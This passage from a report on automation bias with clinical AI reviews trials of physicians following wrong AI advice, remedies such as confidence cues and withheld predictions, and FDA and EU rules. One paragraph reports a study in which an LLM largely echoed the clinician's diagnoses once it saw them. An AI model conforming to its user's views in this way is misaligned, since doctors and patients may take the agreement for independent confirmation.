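Once physicians thought that a source supported the system, they gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Their judgement of the sources still had some value, because in these disagreements they saw support for 71% of the system's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. That difference is why the overall gap is larger than either of the other two, but it is still a weak check on wrong answers. The researchers suggest that physicians often mistook a passage on the right disease or drug for evidence that the answer was correct. The guideline cited for pneumonia in line 6 of the invented account could mislead a doctor in the same way.

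These figures come from only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and the system wrong. The researchers also didn't control which answers had convincing sources. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more willing to say a source supported it.

### Why the results differ

Novices can follow an explanation when the advice is right, but recognising wrong advice often takes expertise. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, where all the advice was right, the marks helped non-specialists most. In the melanoma study, where some of the advice was wrong, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely did this became less accurate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes similar results from skin-disease experiments, in which explanations increased automation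 bias among lay people while experienced physicians were more resilient to wrong advice.

However, wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

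Time probably matters too, though these experiments provide little evidence about it. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, so a doctor who reads 200 words a minute would need nearly a minute to read each one, before checking anything. The radiologists had no time limit. Doctors on a busy ward may read only the diagnosis, or skim the reasons and find them familiar. Either habit would make reliance gaps smaller in practice than in experiments.

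An explanation also needs to contain something the doctor can check that is relevant to the mistake. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared several explanations of software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One let radiologists verify individual lesions, so they could notice when the software had marked a harmless spot, but it didn't help them notice errors in how the software combined the lesions into a stage.

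Some mistakes don't show in the explanation. If a system overlooked the knee operation of the woman with the swollen calf and cited only her haze and fever, a doctor could check every sentence and find it true. If the system instead claimed that both calves looked normal, the doctor could see the error by looking at her legs. Explanations will therefore look more useful in a study where wrong diagnoses come with false claims than in one where they come with true but incomplete ones.

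### Alternatives that researchers have tested

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into two broad groups. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, and others help them understand the system and how reliable it is.

One way to show reliability is to state how likely a suggestion is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them containing deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a score averaged from three models from other companies or model families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

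This is one of the better results for any remedy, and it didn't require an explanation of the diagnosis. The traffic light gives a second opinion from other models, so it will fail when they make the same mistake. The physicians saw both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. A system's own reported confidence may be less useful. In the melanoma study, clinicians trusted predictions equally whether the system reported high or low certainty.

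A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. When the software withheld a prediction, it told clinicians that it was deferring to them. The table covers the diagnoses for which the researchers' method flagged a prediction as potentially harmful:

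| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was unnecessary | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was necessary | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. The researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would probably do worse.

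Clinicians want different things from an uncertain system depending on why it is uncertain. In a survey reported in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 71% wanted a summary of the competing options when the uncertainty lay in the case itself, and 15% wanted the system to abstain. When the system lacked relevant knowledge, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted the system to abstain. The survey didn't test which response leads to better decisions, and the missed treatments in the experiment are a reason for caution about abstention.

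Another idea is to show evidence against the diagnosis as well as for it. For the woman with the swollen calf, a list of findings that pneumonia doesn't explain would have to include the swelling, which might prompt the doctor to ask about recent surgery. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 that compares the clinician's diagnoses with its own and lists supporting and conflicting evidence for each. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources and 82% to 85% with the system. The comparison was only one part of the system, so the trial doesn't show how much the conflicting evidence contributed.

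The trial mainly tested whether clinicians should give their own view before seeing the AI's analysis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the analysis first and 43 gave their own view first. The two groups scored 85% and 82% overall, respectively, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better. That may only mean that the AI was usually right and that clinicians followed it more closely when they saw its analysis first. The trial didn't test deliberately wrong advice, against which an independent first opinion should help most.

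Everett and colleagues also found that the clinicians' diagnoses influenced the AI's. When the AI was given a clinician's three diagnoses first, its own list included all three in 48% of the cases they sampled, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Developers could avoid the problem by having the software finalize its answer before it receives the doctor's.

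Giving an answer first doesn't guarantee that a doctor will stick to it. The physicians in the dermatology study all gave their own answers before seeing the system's, but they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct ones when the system was wrong.

### What this means for rules that rely on independent review

The FDA's exemption for decision support relies on clinicians to review the basis for a recommendation independently. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, points out that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Newer medical trials justify the concern, but they give much less support to independent review as a remedy.

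The dermatology study is the closest test of what the FDA has in mind. Physicians looked at every source, judged whether it supported the answer and made their own decision. Their accuracy rose, and they kept about two-thirds of their right answers when the system was wrong. Losing the other third is still a serious weakness in a safeguard. That estimate is based on few decisions, so the true loss could be from about a fifth to a half. These physicians were also not treating patients under pressure.

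The FDA also treats a ranked list of diagnoses as a sign that software supports a doctor's judgement rather than replacing it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw such a list followed wrong advice most often. One study of an older model does not justify reversing the policy, but the agency should not assume that a list protects doctors from over-reliance.

Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a system are expected to remain aware of automation bias. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice. The course wasn't enough to prevent this, and the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped at all. Ankolekar adds that if a clinician has already deferred to the software, the explanation she gives her patient may only repeat the software's conclusion. The patient would then think a doctor had assessed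 the case independently.

Regulators could require manufacturers to measure the reliance gap. The FDA already requires evidence that radiologists perform better with certain cancer-detection software, and it could ask for separate results for right and wrong suggestions. Suppose clinicians follow 60% of wrong suggestions with one explanation and 70% with another. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 350 decisions on wrong suggestions in each group, or about 70 clinicians in total if each saw ten wrong suggestions. They would need more if some clinicians were much more trusting than others. A manufacturer could afford such a study for a widely used product, but the FDA doesn't review software that qualifies for its exemption, so it couldn't ask for the study during a review.
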